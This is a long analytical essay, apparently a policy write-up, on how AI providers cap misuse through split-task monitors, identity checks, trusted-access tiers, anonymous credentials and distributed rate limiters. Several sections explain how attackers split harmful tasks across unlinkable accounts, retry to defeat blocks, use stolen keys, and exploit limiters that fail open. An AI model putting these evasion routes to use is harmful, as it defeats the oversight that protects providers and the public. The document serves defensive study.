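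The second row seems to contradict the 2026 cluster monitor, which caught about two-thirds of attacks in heavy traffic. Part of the explanation is that Sun and colleagues tested an adaptation of that monitor, with a small language model as the judge. The honest traffic also differed. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web conversations, so a monitor could do well by noticing requests that resembled hacking. The matched requests remove that advantage. Brown and colleagues' test is closer to a provider's average traffic, but the matched requests better represent the honest people whom a strict monitor would refuse.

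The number of honest users who need the same pieces as an attacker probably matters more than the design of the monitor. When the matched honest requests were as few as the attack requests, the running-summary policy cut attack success on the unfamiliar tasks to 40% after one attempt, although success rose to 84% after five. If no honest user needs a certain piece, the provider can block it without affecting honest users. A defender should therefore look for the step in a dangerous project that the fewest honest people need. Some biological work could have such a step, though ordinary programming may not.

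The 1% cap is also a choice. In one of the team's replays, only about 0.06% of benign requests were for any of the pieces. A defender with perfect knowledge could stop every attack in that replay by blocking a quarter of those requests, or about 0.016% of all benign traffic. Sun and colleagues warn that averaging over all traffic makes a disruptive defence look minor. That's a fair complaint when working programmers lose a quarter of their requests. A provider worried about a pandemic might accept the disruption, though no real provider has the perfect knowledge that this result requires.

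The proof also assumes that the provider can't link the attacker's accounts and that the attacker's requests are indistinguishable from honest ones in everything the provider records. The tasks must share no pieces, and the attacker must have no other source for them. The experiments used constructed traffic, so they show how the defences fail but can't be used to estimate how often real attackers would succeed. Sun and colleagues also tested only defences that judge requests. The theorem doesn't cover evidence from outside the provider's records, such as reliable proof that two accounts belong to one person.

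### What a cap on attempts would add

The provider can do better when it can recognise honest users. Suppose the honest requests for a piece keep coming from the same established accounts, while the attacker uses new ones. The provider can then refuse a new account's first request for one necessary piece and let the established accounts continue. If the provider has perfect knowledge of the pieces, this rule stops every one-attempt attack and blocks only about 0.80% of the matched benign requests.

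Retries undo much of this protection. With an allowed false-block rate of 1%, attack success rises from zero after one attempt to 37% after two and 92% after sixteen. Most honest populations would fall somewhere between the example's established accounts and a crowd of newcomers. Sun and colleagues tested 800 random arrangements between those extremes and found that, with the same allowed false-block rate, a similar rule let through a median of 80% of one-attempt attacks.

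Sun and colleagues list rate limits and costly retries among the possible remedies. By their formulas, a cap on attempts would help much more when honest users are recognisable. Cutting attempts from sixteen to one then lowers attack success from 92% to zero, whereas cutting them from five to one lowers it only from 99.2% to 96% when attackers and honest users look alike.

An ordinary rate limit wouldn't provide that cap, because a limit of one attempt a day only delays the sixteenth attempt until the sixteenth day. The provider would need to limit total attempts at the same piece, recognise a reworded request as another attempt, and track the person across accounts. Honest users who were refused by mistake would lose the chance to try again.

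## Would identity checks repair the count?

If a provider could tie every account to a verified person, it could count each person's requests across accounts and keep the pieces of a split task in one history. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* lists better enforcement of rate limits among the reasons for such checks. But people can steal, rent or fake identities, so a check mostly makes extra accounts more expensive, and its value depends on whether an attacker can afford them.

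### What a campaign pays for identities

Suppose each identity costs c to obtain and yields q answers before the provider bans it. An actor who wants V answers needs V/q identities and pays

cV/q.

In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, V was about 16 million and q about 667, which means about 24,000 identities. The table shows what those identities would cost at two invented prices, and does the same for three other projects. The second project in the table is included because extraction campaigns against Google's models sometimes exceed 100 million prompts, according to Techzine. The spammer and the novice come from earlier examples, and the novice's five answers per identity are invented.

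| Project | Answers wanted | Answers per identity | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, February 2026 scale | 16 million | 667 | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| Larger distillation campaign | 100 million | 667 | $750,000 | $7.5 million |
| One day of spam | 1 million | 1,445 | $3,465 | $34,650 |
| Novice's weapon project | 120 | 5 | $120 | $1,200 |

A bill of $120,000 would stop a student or a small research group, and $1.2 million might stop a start-up. Neither is likely to stop a large company that already spends heavily on training models. At $50 an identity, the spammer pays about 3.5 cents per message, so any campaign that earns less than that per message loses money. The novice pays $1,200 for 24 identities, which is 4% of the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues assume. Each identity would have to cost $1,250 to use up that budget.

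The provider can also raise the cost by lowering q. If an account sends 860 requests a day, banning it after one day instead of ten means that getting the same number of answers takes ten times as many identities. A rate limit has the same effect if it is low enough to reduce the number of requests the account sends before the ban.

The formula treats c as fixed, which probably understates the cost of a large campaign. If each person can verify only one account, an actor needs the documents of 24,000 people, and the last thousand will be harder to get than the first.

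### The checks in use in 2026

OpenAI has tightened its rule on reusing an ID for verification. Under the original rule, from April 2025, one ID could verify one organization every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to verifying one account or organization. The person needs a physical, unexpired government ID from a supported country and may have to take a selfie. Businesses may have to provide registration numbers and official documents.

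OpenAI requires verification only for certain products, features and models, and a customer who fails keeps their existing access. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check, run by the company Persona, for "a few use cases". An actor who needs only the features that don't require verification can get each account as easily as before.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have stricter programs, often called trusted access, in which approved customers get fewer refusals on sensitive work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers for security professionals, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two.

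| Tier | Who can apply | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | ID or business check; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Evidence of security-testing work; staff background checks; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | In-depth review with the US government; up to 25 users |
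| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | For individuals, an ID check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Separate approval and stronger verification |

These programs depend much less on payment than ordinary usage tiers do. OpenAI tells customers that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if, among other conditions, its business registration is at least a year old. An impostor would therefore have to plan a year ahead or take over an existing firm.

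Anthropic's caps on users also work more like an interlock than most rate limits do. On its API platform, the cap counts people, and if an organization exceeds the cap for its tier, every workspace loses the special access to the risky capability until the number of users is back within the cap.

The programs also restrict the pooling that makes resellers hard to police. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or share it with outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients, and does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialized model, only from approved networks by default (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Riley adds that Google also gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model.

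OpenAI has a parallel program for biology, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI asks an organization to prove its identity and show that the research fits its mission. The customer must name someone to watch for insider threats and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. That deadline limits only the part of the response delay that comes after the customer suspects misuse.

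Educational, research and start-up accounts attract fraud because they often come with free credit. According to *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), AI start-ups can get up to $350,000 in credit from Google and up to $100,000 from Anthropic. Anthropic said in its February disclosure that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters most often exploited. Only a principal investigator, or the equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit institution can register for Anthropic's team plan for scientists. Once verified, the investigator can add the lab's other researchers. This is practical for a real lab, but someone who passes verification by posing as an investigator could add many fake researchers.

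Even a perfect identity check would leave much of the risk in place. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) argues that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, what systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. An identity check helps only with the first. Anthropic therefore keeps most customers' data in its cyber program to monitor for misuse.

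### Why account prices doubled

In September 2026, Google reported that average underground marketplace prices for AI-related accounts had more than doubled that year, according to SecurityBrief. Identity checks may have raised prices by making identities scarce, but higher demand for accounts could also explain the increase.

The number of sales helps distinguish the two explanations. If checks reduce supply while demand stays the same, prices go up and sales go down. If demand grows, both go up. The Japanese technology site ITmedia reports that Google saw sharp increases in both buyers and sellers, and attributes the higher prices to the cost of the powerful models that attackers want. In the first quarter of 2026, the security company Kasada counted an average of 3,845 paid AI accounts sold each day on the criminal marketplaces it monitors, up from six a day three months earlier, with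 supply "essentially flat". Both reports suggest that demand is the main cause of the higher prices.

Checks may still have contributed, since prices would have risen less if sellers could have registered accounts freely. The average price may also have risen because buyers moved to more expensive account types, such as paid coding agents. None of these sources separates the effects.

Resellers can still undercut the providers. Kirk found them advertising access at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices. These discounts apply to use of the models, so they aren't directly comparable with the price of an account, but they suggest that identities remain a small part of a reseller's costs. If c doubled from $5 to $10, identities for the February campaigns would cost $240,000 instead of $120,000, which would deter few companies that could afford the lower sum.

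### Stolen and rented identities

A thief can skip the check by taking over an account that has already passed it. Kirk's team examined data that malware had collected from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data contained thousands of valid session tokens (the files that keep a user logged in) for major technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. Someone who copies a session token gets into the account without a password or a second login check.

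Stolen accounts can also have a much larger q than new ones. One victim Kirk describes had a bill of nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud. Even Anthropic's lowest published limits allow 800 answers a minute. At that rate, an account with no monthly spend cap could produce 16 million answers in two weeks if nobody noticed. The actor would then need one identity instead of 24,000, and could pay a great deal for it.

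Providers can make stolen credentials less useful. A key that expires within seven days gives a thief at most a week, and a thief can't use a key from outside the networks it is restricted to. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys even in its lowest cyber tier. These measures don't help if the thief works from inside the victim's systems. ITmedia, citing Google's report, describes an intrusion in which the attacker entered a company's cloud environment, switched on its AI services and requested a larger quota of graphics processors in the company's name.

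Kirk's team at Okta, which recommends passkeys, has not yet seen them used in sign-up fraud. This may be because fraudsters prefer services that don't require them. Passkeys protect existing accounts against stolen passwords, but they are weaker evidence that two accounts belong to different people, because one device can create separate passkeys for many accounts.

Rented identities are harder to detect. If someone accepts $50 to show a passport and take a selfie, the document is real and the face matches it, so the provider correctly verifies a person who will never use the account. The rule of one account per person helps, because each helper can be used only once, and a helper who can be traced has some reason to refuse. This would hinder large campaigns most, since a person who needs one extra account may only have to ask a relative.

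### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks burden honest customers too. When Anthropic introduced its checks, TechRadar reported that some users worried about how the company would store and use their data. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID images and selfies, that its own staff look at them only when needed, such as for an appeal, and that it does not train models on them. This reduces the number of copies, but a breach at Persona could still expose people's documents.

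Other people can't pass the check. OpenAI's identity check excludes anyone without a physical ID from a supported country, and staff can't override a result or give more details about it. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer with a valid ID complains of being refused without a reason or a chance to retry. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who still can't verify.

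Supporters of checks can reply that providers demand them only for some capabilities, so most customers keep ordinary access. This answers the exclusion objection well, but it also limits how far the checks can repair the count. Exclusion can even strengthen resellers, because honest customers who turn to one add traffic that helps hide its dangerous customers.

### Quotas without names

Cryptographers have a way to limit a person's requests without recording who sent them. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how this could work for AI agents that visit websites, using Privacy Pass, a protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Suppose a website allows each user of an AI platform 100 requests an hour.

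The first step is to issue tokens. The user logs in to the platform, which confirms to an issuer that this user may have 100 tokens. For each token, the user's software makes a long random number k and has the issuer sign it without seeing it. In the common RSA version, leaving out some safety details, the issuer has a public key (n, e) and a secret exponent d. The software encodes k as a number m, picks another random number r and sends

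m·rᵉ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ·r mod n, because the keys are chosen so that (rᵉ)ᵈ leaves r. The software divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a valid signature on m. The factor r hid m throughout, so the issuer can't recognise the token later.

To present a token, the software sends k and its signature with a request. The website checks the signature with the issuer's public key. A valid signature proves that the issuer approved the token but doesn't reveal which user received it.

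The website detects overuse by keeping a list of every k it has seen and refusing any repeat. A user with 100 tokens can therefore make 100 requests, and the website can enforce the limit without an account, a network address or a name.

This takes about 500 kilobytes of messages for every 1,000 tokens. The IETF is considering a more compact design, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), in which one credential allows N requests at each website that accepts it. Each request carries a tag computed from the credential's secret, the website's identity and a number between 1 and N. Using the same number twice at one website produces the same tag, so request N + 1 reveals that a user has exceeded the limit, but not who the user is. Websites can't match their tags to tell that they have the same visitor.

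A credential limits people only if each person can get one, or a few. Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, says a rate limit must be tied to something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription. It has sketched a system called PACT in which many organizations could vouch for users on this basis. To protect privacy, a website would learn only that some organization on its approved list had vouched for the visitor. Mozilla acknowledges that every newcomer must then get the same initial allowance, set for the weakest organization on the list. In the cost model, an attacker pays the lowest c available. If a list accepted both $50 identity checks and email accounts that cost 10 cents, the 24,000 identities would cost $2,400.

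The privacy also hinders monitors, which is the larger problem for AI safety. Suppose someone splits a harmful task into twelve requests. Under ordinary accounts, a monitor like the one Brown and colleagues built can read the twelve together. With ARC, the provider can't tell that they came from one person. Sun and colleagues' proof about split tasks assumed that the provider couldn't link the attacker's accounts, and anonymous credentials would make every customer's requests unlinkable by design. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft proposal for identifying agents this way, accepts this and rules out both lists of banned agents and audits of an agent's behaviour. A monitor that groups requests by content would still work.

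Another IETF design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, recovers part of the history. The credential contains a hidden balance. The user proves that the balance is high enough without revealing it, and the website subtracts credits and issues a new credential for the remainder. Cloudflare proposes subtracting more for suspicious requests. If a credential starts with 100 credits and a suspicious request uses 20 instead of the ordinary 1, five suspicious requests use it up. The website can also block the user by refusing to issue a new credential, which ARC alone doesn't allow.

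That would help against slow misuse if a classifier recognises some of the harmful requests. It does much less against a split task, because a balance adds up the charges without combining the contents of the requests. Twelve harmless-looking parts of a harmful task use 12 credits, the same as twelve requests from an honest user.

Apple uses Privacy Pass to admit users to Private Cloud Compute, its cloud service for AI, without linking their activity to their identity. For a provider worried about weapons or cyberattacks, such anonymous credentials are probably better suited to low-risk features, where a quota is enough. The provider would probably require named access for capabilities where it needs to see a user's history.

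### Sharing between providers

One identity can be used at several providers. If m of them offer equally useful answers and each allows q before a ban, the identity yields mq answers and the total cost falls to

cV/(mq).

With three providers, the February-sized campaign at $50 an identity would cost $400,000 instead of $1.2 million. If the first provider to detect misuse could alert the others at once, the cost could return to nearly $1.2 million. Sharing alerts can therefore raise the campaign's cost about as much as tripling the price of an identity, without asking customers for more documents.

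Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Indicators such as network addresses and payment patterns help investigators recognise a campaign, but they don't give providers a combined count of each person's requests. Providers would have to match their customer records to produce that count, and Anthropic restricts this by promising that verification data will stay between the user, Anthropic and its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires otherwise.

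Scrambling the ID numbers before sharing them wouldn't solve the privacy problem. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so anyone who knew the scrambling method could try them all. Cryptographic protocols can let two companies compare their lists without revealing the customers they don't share, but the companies would still learn which customers they have in common.

PACT also includes a shared rate limit, which one service would run for several websites. Bad behaviour on one site would reduce a visitor's access on all of them, and the service could not trace the visitor from site to site. Mozilla designed this for the web and has not finished the details. AI providers could in principle adopt something similar, but they would have to agree on which requests count as bad behaviour.

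Sharing flags between providers would also make mistakes more harmful. In the earlier example of a system for finding fraudulent accounts, about 82% of the flagged accounts belonged to honest customers. If providers acted automatically on each other's flags, one company's error could lock someone out of every major model. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's test for anonymous credentials, which asks whether anyone in the world could still build their own device and browser and reach the web. If not, "we should stop." A shared blacklist of people would need at least a human review before each entry and a way to appeal.

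### Measuring what a check adds

A provider could measure how much a check raises the cost of misuse by hiring a red team to get around it. The team would try to obtain, say, 100 working identities before the check is introduced and 100 afterwards, and record what each one cost (c) and how many answers it got before a ban (q). If c rose from $5 to $50 and q didn't change, misuse would cost ten times as much. But the team couldn't lawfully buy stolen accounts, so experts would have to estimate their price. If a stolen account with the same q cost $8, an actor would buy that instead, and the cost of misuse would rise by only 60%.

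Underground prices would be better evidence if someone compared two kinds of account in the same market. Suppose a provider introduces an identity check for one model but not another, and over the next six months the price of an account rises from $5 to $30 for the first and from $5 to $10 for the second. Growing demand would explain the doubling in both prices, and the check might explain the remaining threefold increase in the first. The comparison would mislead if demand for the first model had grown faster, or if buyers who couldn't afford the first had switched to the second and raised its price.

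Providers would also need to publish how many honest applicants they turn away, and how much of the misuse they later find came from accounts that had passed the identity check. If most of that misuse came from hijacked accounts, stricter document checks at sign-up would do little to prevent it, and the money would be better spent on shorter-lived keys and on detecting theft faster.

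## Does a limit that has been reached stop the traffic?

Even when a count is tied to the right person, it protects people only if the service refuses the next request once the count reaches the limit. In the failure formula, e is the chance that the service fails to refuse that request. This chance can be close to zero on a single computer, but large AI services run on many computers, which have to agree on the count.

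### Many servers, one limit

Suppose a service has 20 servers and allows each customer 100 requests a minute. If each server keeps its own count, a customer whose requests are spread evenly across the servers can send 2,000 a minute without being refused, which is the limit multiplied by the number of servers. Apigee's *Antipattern*, part of a guide to mistakes in managing APIs with Google's software, warns that customers will probably exceed a quota set up this way.

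Giving each server a limit of 5 would bring the total back to 100. But a customer whose requests all reached the same server would then get only 5 a minute.

A common compromise is for the servers to share their counts every s seconds. If a customer sends a requests per second, up to as of them can arrive between one update and the next, so the most that can pass in one period is the smaller of

NL and L + as.

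With updates every five seconds, a customer who sends 10 requests a second gets at most 150 through in the first minute, and one who sends 100 a second gets at most 600. At 1,000 a second, at most 2,000 get through, because each server still stops at its own count of 100.

If the count resets every minute, the same excess can pass every minute. A sliding window can compensate by admitting fewer requests afterwards. API7's *Improve Rate Limiting Accuracy Across Gateway Instances* explains that an initial burst can still reach NL, the limit L multiplied by the number of gateway instances N, but later windows make up for it. API7 recommends an update interval of at most about 5% of the window, or three seconds for a one-minute limit. Admitting fewer requests later protects a server from overload, but it doesn't prevent harm done in the initial burst.

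### Two requests for the last place

Servers that share a single counter can still let too many requests through. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, gives the example of a counter at 31 when two servers each receive a request at the same time. Both servers read 31, add one and write 32, although the count should now be 33. If the limit were 32, both requests would get through, exceeding the limit by one, and the counter would show no violation.

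The remedy is to read the count, compare it with the limit and record the new request in one indivisible step. Guan does this with a short script inside the counting database, which runs only one script at a time. If only the addition were indivisible, the count would be correct, but two simultaneous requests could still both pass the comparison before either was added.

On an ordinary website, the gap between reading and writing may last a millisecond, so the race is rare. The gap can be much longer for an agent's budget, because the software may record the cost of a model's answer only after the answer arrives. Khan (2026) tested this in *Token Budgets* with three sub-agents (agents started by another agent) that shared a budget of 60 thousandths of a cent. Each made one model call that cost 23 thousandths. The program checked the budget before each call and recorded the cost afterwards,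 so all three sub-agents passed the check before any cost appeared. Together they spent 69 thousandths in all 30 trials. When the program instead locked the budget and set money aside before each call, none of the 30 trials went over budget.

The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the race happens but not how often it happens in practice. Khan also catalogued 110 public reports and requests about agents' budgets, and 11 of them involved this kind of delegation.

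Even a single agent can overspend if the check comes too late. Khan ran an agent stuck in a retry loop under five existing controls, with a spend cap of two cents. All five let it overspend in all 30 trials. Some counted steps or turns instead of money, and the others checked the cost after each call, so they could block only the next one.

### When the limiter breaks

A server sometimes loses contact with the shared count because the network fails or the counting service crashes. It then has to fail open (let requests through without a check) or fail closed (refuse them all). Guan chooses availability, arguing that losing a few counts is better than dropping all legitimate traffic.

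Commercial services often make the same choice. AWS's *Usage plans and API keys for REST APIs in API Gateway* tells developers that the limits they set for their customers are "not hard limits", and that they shouldn't rely on these limits to control costs or block access. It recommends separate budget and firewall products for those purposes. According to AWS's *Test usage plans for REST APIs in API Gateway*, the gateway still serves a request when an internal error prevents it from enforcing a limit. It logs the error, and AWS tells developers they "can ignore such occasional errors".

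Envoy, an open-source program that many companies use to route traffic between their services, also fails open by default. According to Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)*, the counting service has 20 milliseconds to reply unless the operator changes the setting. If no reply comes, Envoy lets the request through unless the operator has turned on an option called "failure_mode_deny". Heavy traffic, which the limit is often meant to control, can therefore stop the limit from working by slowing the counting service's replies past 20 milliseconds, even if the service doesn't crash.

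Google's outage of June 12, 2025 shows why companies worry about limiters that block traffic when they break. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), someone added a policy with blank fields to the system that checks quotas, and the system copied it around the world within seconds. New code that read the blank fields had no proper error handling, so the quota checkers crashed repeatedly in every region.

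Comparing two hourly losses can help an operator choose whether a broken limiter should fail open or fail closed. Failing open allows the harm that the limit normally prevents, and failing closed refuses all honest traffic. The operator should fail closed if an hour of that harm would be worse than an hour of refusing honest traffic.

Suppose a chatbot service handles a million honest requests an hour, and each refusal costs one cent in lost business. Then C is $10,000, and failing closed is justified only if the limit prevents more than that much harm every hour. Suppose instead that a company's purchasing agent places 20 orders an hour, and delaying an order by an hour costs $5. Then C is $100. If the agent, without a limit, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of placing $250,000 in unwanted orders, H is $250, which is more than C, so the company should fail closed.

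How often the limiter breaks doesn't affect this choice, because it multiplies both losses equally. But the choice does depend on whether attacks and breakdowns coincide. If an attack can slow the limiter, or attackers can tell when it is down, H is higher during a breakdown than on an average day.

The duration of the misuse matters too. A limiter that fails open 0.1% of the time enforces no limit for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. An attack that lasts a minute and starts at random has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in that time. Someone who sends requests all month will almost certainly get some through while the limiter is open, but only during those 43 minutes. That could be enough for a single dangerous command, but it would add little to an attempt to copy a model.

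### A spend cap that lags

Spend caps take longer to stop traffic, because the billing system needs time to add up the charges. In March 2026 Stephen and Babar announced that the monthly caps Gemini customers can set for a project take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and that customers pay for any use in the meantime. The overrun is the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case in which a thief with stolen keys spent nearly $1 million in under eight hours. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would allow an overrun of roughly $20,000.

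At that speed, a $250 cap with a ten-minute delay would stop the spending at about $20,250. This is 81 times the cap but 98% less than $1 million, so a late cap is well worth having to protect against a large bill. It protects much less against misuse of the model's answers. The thief made over 500,000 calls, or more than 10,000 every ten minutes, so more than 10,000 could go through before the cap took effect.

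A rate limit can keep spending beyond the cap small. If the cap takes ten minutes to respond, the operator must limit spending to $50 a minute to keep the overrun within $500. Without such a limit, a burst of requests can end before the cap responds. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

Google also offers spend caps through its general cloud billing system. These use estimated costs, which are available sooner than the final charges, but Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that enforcement still isn't instant and suggests setting the cap slightly below the true maximum. When the cap takes effect, it blocks new requests but lets those in progress finish. Google gives a similar warning about batch jobs and agent sessions for the project caps in its developer console. An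 agent session can run for a long time, so one already in progress may cost far more than a single answer.

Customers can also lift a cap to restore service. The cap then won't trigger again until the next month unless someone raises its amount, so an employee who lifts the cap without raising the amount may leave the project uncapped for weeks.

Some providers have no such cap. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that many providers avoid interrupting customers' work by letting them use unlimited text tokens and billing them later.

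In a *Feature Request* on Google's forum, one developer called the ten-minute delay an unacceptable financial risk and asked for a prepaid balance with instant refusals. Google now puts new Gemini customers on a prepaid plan by default. But according to its billing guide, a balance can still go negative because the system may take time to cut off a customer who has run out of credit. Prepayment sets a strict limit on spending only if the system deducts the money before the model processes the request.

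### Strict counting and its price

Engineers can build limiters that don't overshoot. The table compares several designs for a limit of L, assuming that each works as intended.

| Design | Most that can pass in one period | If a server loses contact with the others | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate full limit on each of N servers | NL | It carries on as before | Large overshoot |
| Counts shared every s seconds | The smaller of NL and L + as | It falls back on its own count | Overshoot during bursts |
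| A fixed share of the limit for each server | L | It continues until its share runs out | Refusals while other servers have room |
| One counter with indivisible updates | L | It must refuse | Delay and outages |
| Reservation before use | L, if no estimate is too low | It must refuse | Quota held but not used |

The single counter adds a message to every request, and the delay can matter for ordinary web services. Guan contrasts this design with a system at the software company Databricks, which reports counts in batches and lets traffic briefly exceed the limit to improve its slowest response times tenfold. Strict counting is better suited to a model that takes several seconds to answer, since an extra 20 milliseconds would hardly be noticeable.

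A provider can also divide its customers among many machines, keeping each customer's count in one place, so that no single machine has to handle all the traffic. Keeping the service available is harder. If the counter works 99.9% of the time and the service refuses requests whenever the counter is down, customers lose about 43 minutes of service a month.

Backup copies reduce the outages but can introduce counting errors. Guan describes a database that confirms a new count before copying it to the backups. If the main copy crashes before it sends the new count, a backup takes over with the old one, and customers regain some of the quota they had already used. A strict limiter has to wait until enough copies hold the new count, which adds more delay.

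Reservation solves a different problem, which is that nobody knows the exact cost of a model's answer in advance. Let B be the budget, S the amount already spent and R the amount reserved for calls still in progress. Before a new call, the software estimates the most it could cost, r, and allows the call only if

S + R + r ≤ B.

It adds r to R in the same indivisible step. When the call ends, it moves the actual cost to S and releases the rest. If no call costs more than its reservation, S cannot exceed B.

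*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes reserving quota for a call from a preliminary check, which tests whether the call would fit but holds no quota for it. If a failure leaves it unclear how much a call used, the software charges the full reservation. That can waste quota but can't cause an overrun. However, if the accounting fails after an agent has acted on the outside world, that failure doesn't undo the action.

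Khan tested reservations in 160 runs with varied model outputs and found no overruns and no wrongful refusals. For a single agent, a four-line counter using the same cost estimates worked as well as Khan's more complex software. A small developer can therefore enforce strict spending limits, at least until several agents share one budget.

Khan's method leaves quota idle because, by default, it reserves four to six times the actual cost. In the trials with three sub-agents, it reserved 31 for each call, so only one call fitted within the budget of 60, although two would have cost 46. Counting the text tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the true cost but adds about one to two seconds per call. The method is also less reliable for reasoning models. The provider charges for the hidden text they produce, but a limit on the length of the visible answer may not restrict it. For those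 models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls on reasoning.

Dividing the budget in advance removes the need for contact. When Khan split a budget of 60 among the three sub-agents, each had 20. None could start, because each needed to reserve 31. With a budget of 100, each had 33 and all three finished, using a total of 69.

### Where strictness is worth the price

Strict counting is worthwhile when each action above the limit could do serious harm and honest users can tolerate a delay. Payments, large orders and deletions by agents often meet both conditions. So does a cap on how many people can use a specialized model for cyberattacks, because the list of users changes slowly and a short delay in adding someone does little damage.

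Stopping traffic exactly at the limit matters less when the risk is someone copying a model, since a few hundred extra answers make no difference, or when a single answer could do the harm. In either case, a provider would gain more by making sure the limiter doesn't fail open for hours unnoticed.

A service can treat actions differently according to their risk. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a design for supervising AI systems, does this when a safety check takes too long to reply. The system blocks high-risk actions and sends them for urgent review. It may allow lower-risk ones, but it must log them and alert someone. The same rule would suit a rate limiter. For example, an office assistant that can't reach its usage counter could keep reading documents but stop sending payments.

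Failing closed is safe only if stopping is safe. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a control system for robots that halts all actions if its supervising software crashes, and acknowledges that halting can itself cause failures when timing is critical. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses this by authorizing a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping movement, releasing a dangerous grip or requesting human help. A limiter on a software agent needs similar exceptions. An agent that has moved half a company's records may do more damage by stopping there than by moving them back, so its operator should reserve some quota for undoing work and calling for help.

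### Breaking a limiter on purpose

A customer can easily check that a limit works under normal conditions. *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, by the Japanese cloud services company G-gen, describes such a test of Google's new spend caps. G-gen set a cap of ¥100 on a service, used the service until the cap took effect, and confirmed that it could no longer deploy a new program there. This kind of test shows that the cap eventually works. To learn how far a fast sender could overrun it, or what happens when part of it fails, the tester has to create those conditions deliberately.

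The table lists six suggested tests for a limit that is supposed to fail closed. An operator can run them on a separate copy of the system, with harmless requests.

| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Stops the counting service | The system refuses new requests and alerts staff |
| Slows the counting service past its time limit | The same |
| Disconnects one server from the rest | That server refuses requests or stays within its share |
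| Sends many requests at once, through different servers, when one place is left | Exactly one gets through |
| Crashes the main copy of the count partway through a period | The backup takes over with the full count |
| Loads a policy with blank fields | The limiter rejects it and keeps the old policy |

Google's outage is the reason for the last test. Google had released the new code region by region, which should have exposed a fault early, but the faulty part never ran during the release because no policy triggered it.

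The tester should record how many requests passed above the limit and how long it took before anyone noticed. Some systems already collect the necessary data. Envoy's *Rate limit* describes a running total of requests that Envoy let through because the counting service failed. If the tester stops the counting service and requests still get through, but the total stays at zero, the operator is also missing failures in the live system. For a limit that serves as a safeguard, staff should also investigate the AWS errors that developers "can ignore", since each one marks a request that no limit applied to.

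*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes a coding agent in which a program asks a model whether each proposed action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program returns an ordinary "allow". Two later checks would block the action if they received an error, but they receive the "allow" instead. Each check could pass its own test and the agent would still go ahead, so Sakharov's warning about testing only one part of a protective chain applies here too.

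A few successful tests are also weak evidence. If a limiter holds in all of n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Thirty successes are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300. Repeating the same test 300 times wouldn't be enough, because a race condition may never occur if the requests always arrive in the same order. The tester has to vary the timing, the servers and the fault between trials.

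## Can traffic go round the limiter?

Fault tests like these show whether a limiter refuses the excess requests that reach it, but not whether traffic can bypass it. There are four main ways this can happen. An intruder may hold credentials that can change the limit, or find an endpoint that has no limiter. A customer may buy the same model from several clouds, each of which counts requests separately. Anyone may download a model and run it on their own machine, where no provider counts the requests.

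### Credentials that can change the limit

Criminals have been stealing access to AI models since at least 2024. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) describes intruders who took a company's cloud credentials to reach a Claude model. They first checked each credential's permissions and quota without sending a real question to any model. Sysdig, the security company that discovered the scheme, estimated that such a theft could cost the victim over $46,000 a day.

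The thefts have since grown. On November 2, 2026, Google and its security business Mandiant reported on that year's break-ins at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia-Pacific. They found that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some companies before anyone revoked the access, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A Google adviser says in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* that the company's analysts had seen only a few cases at the start of the year.

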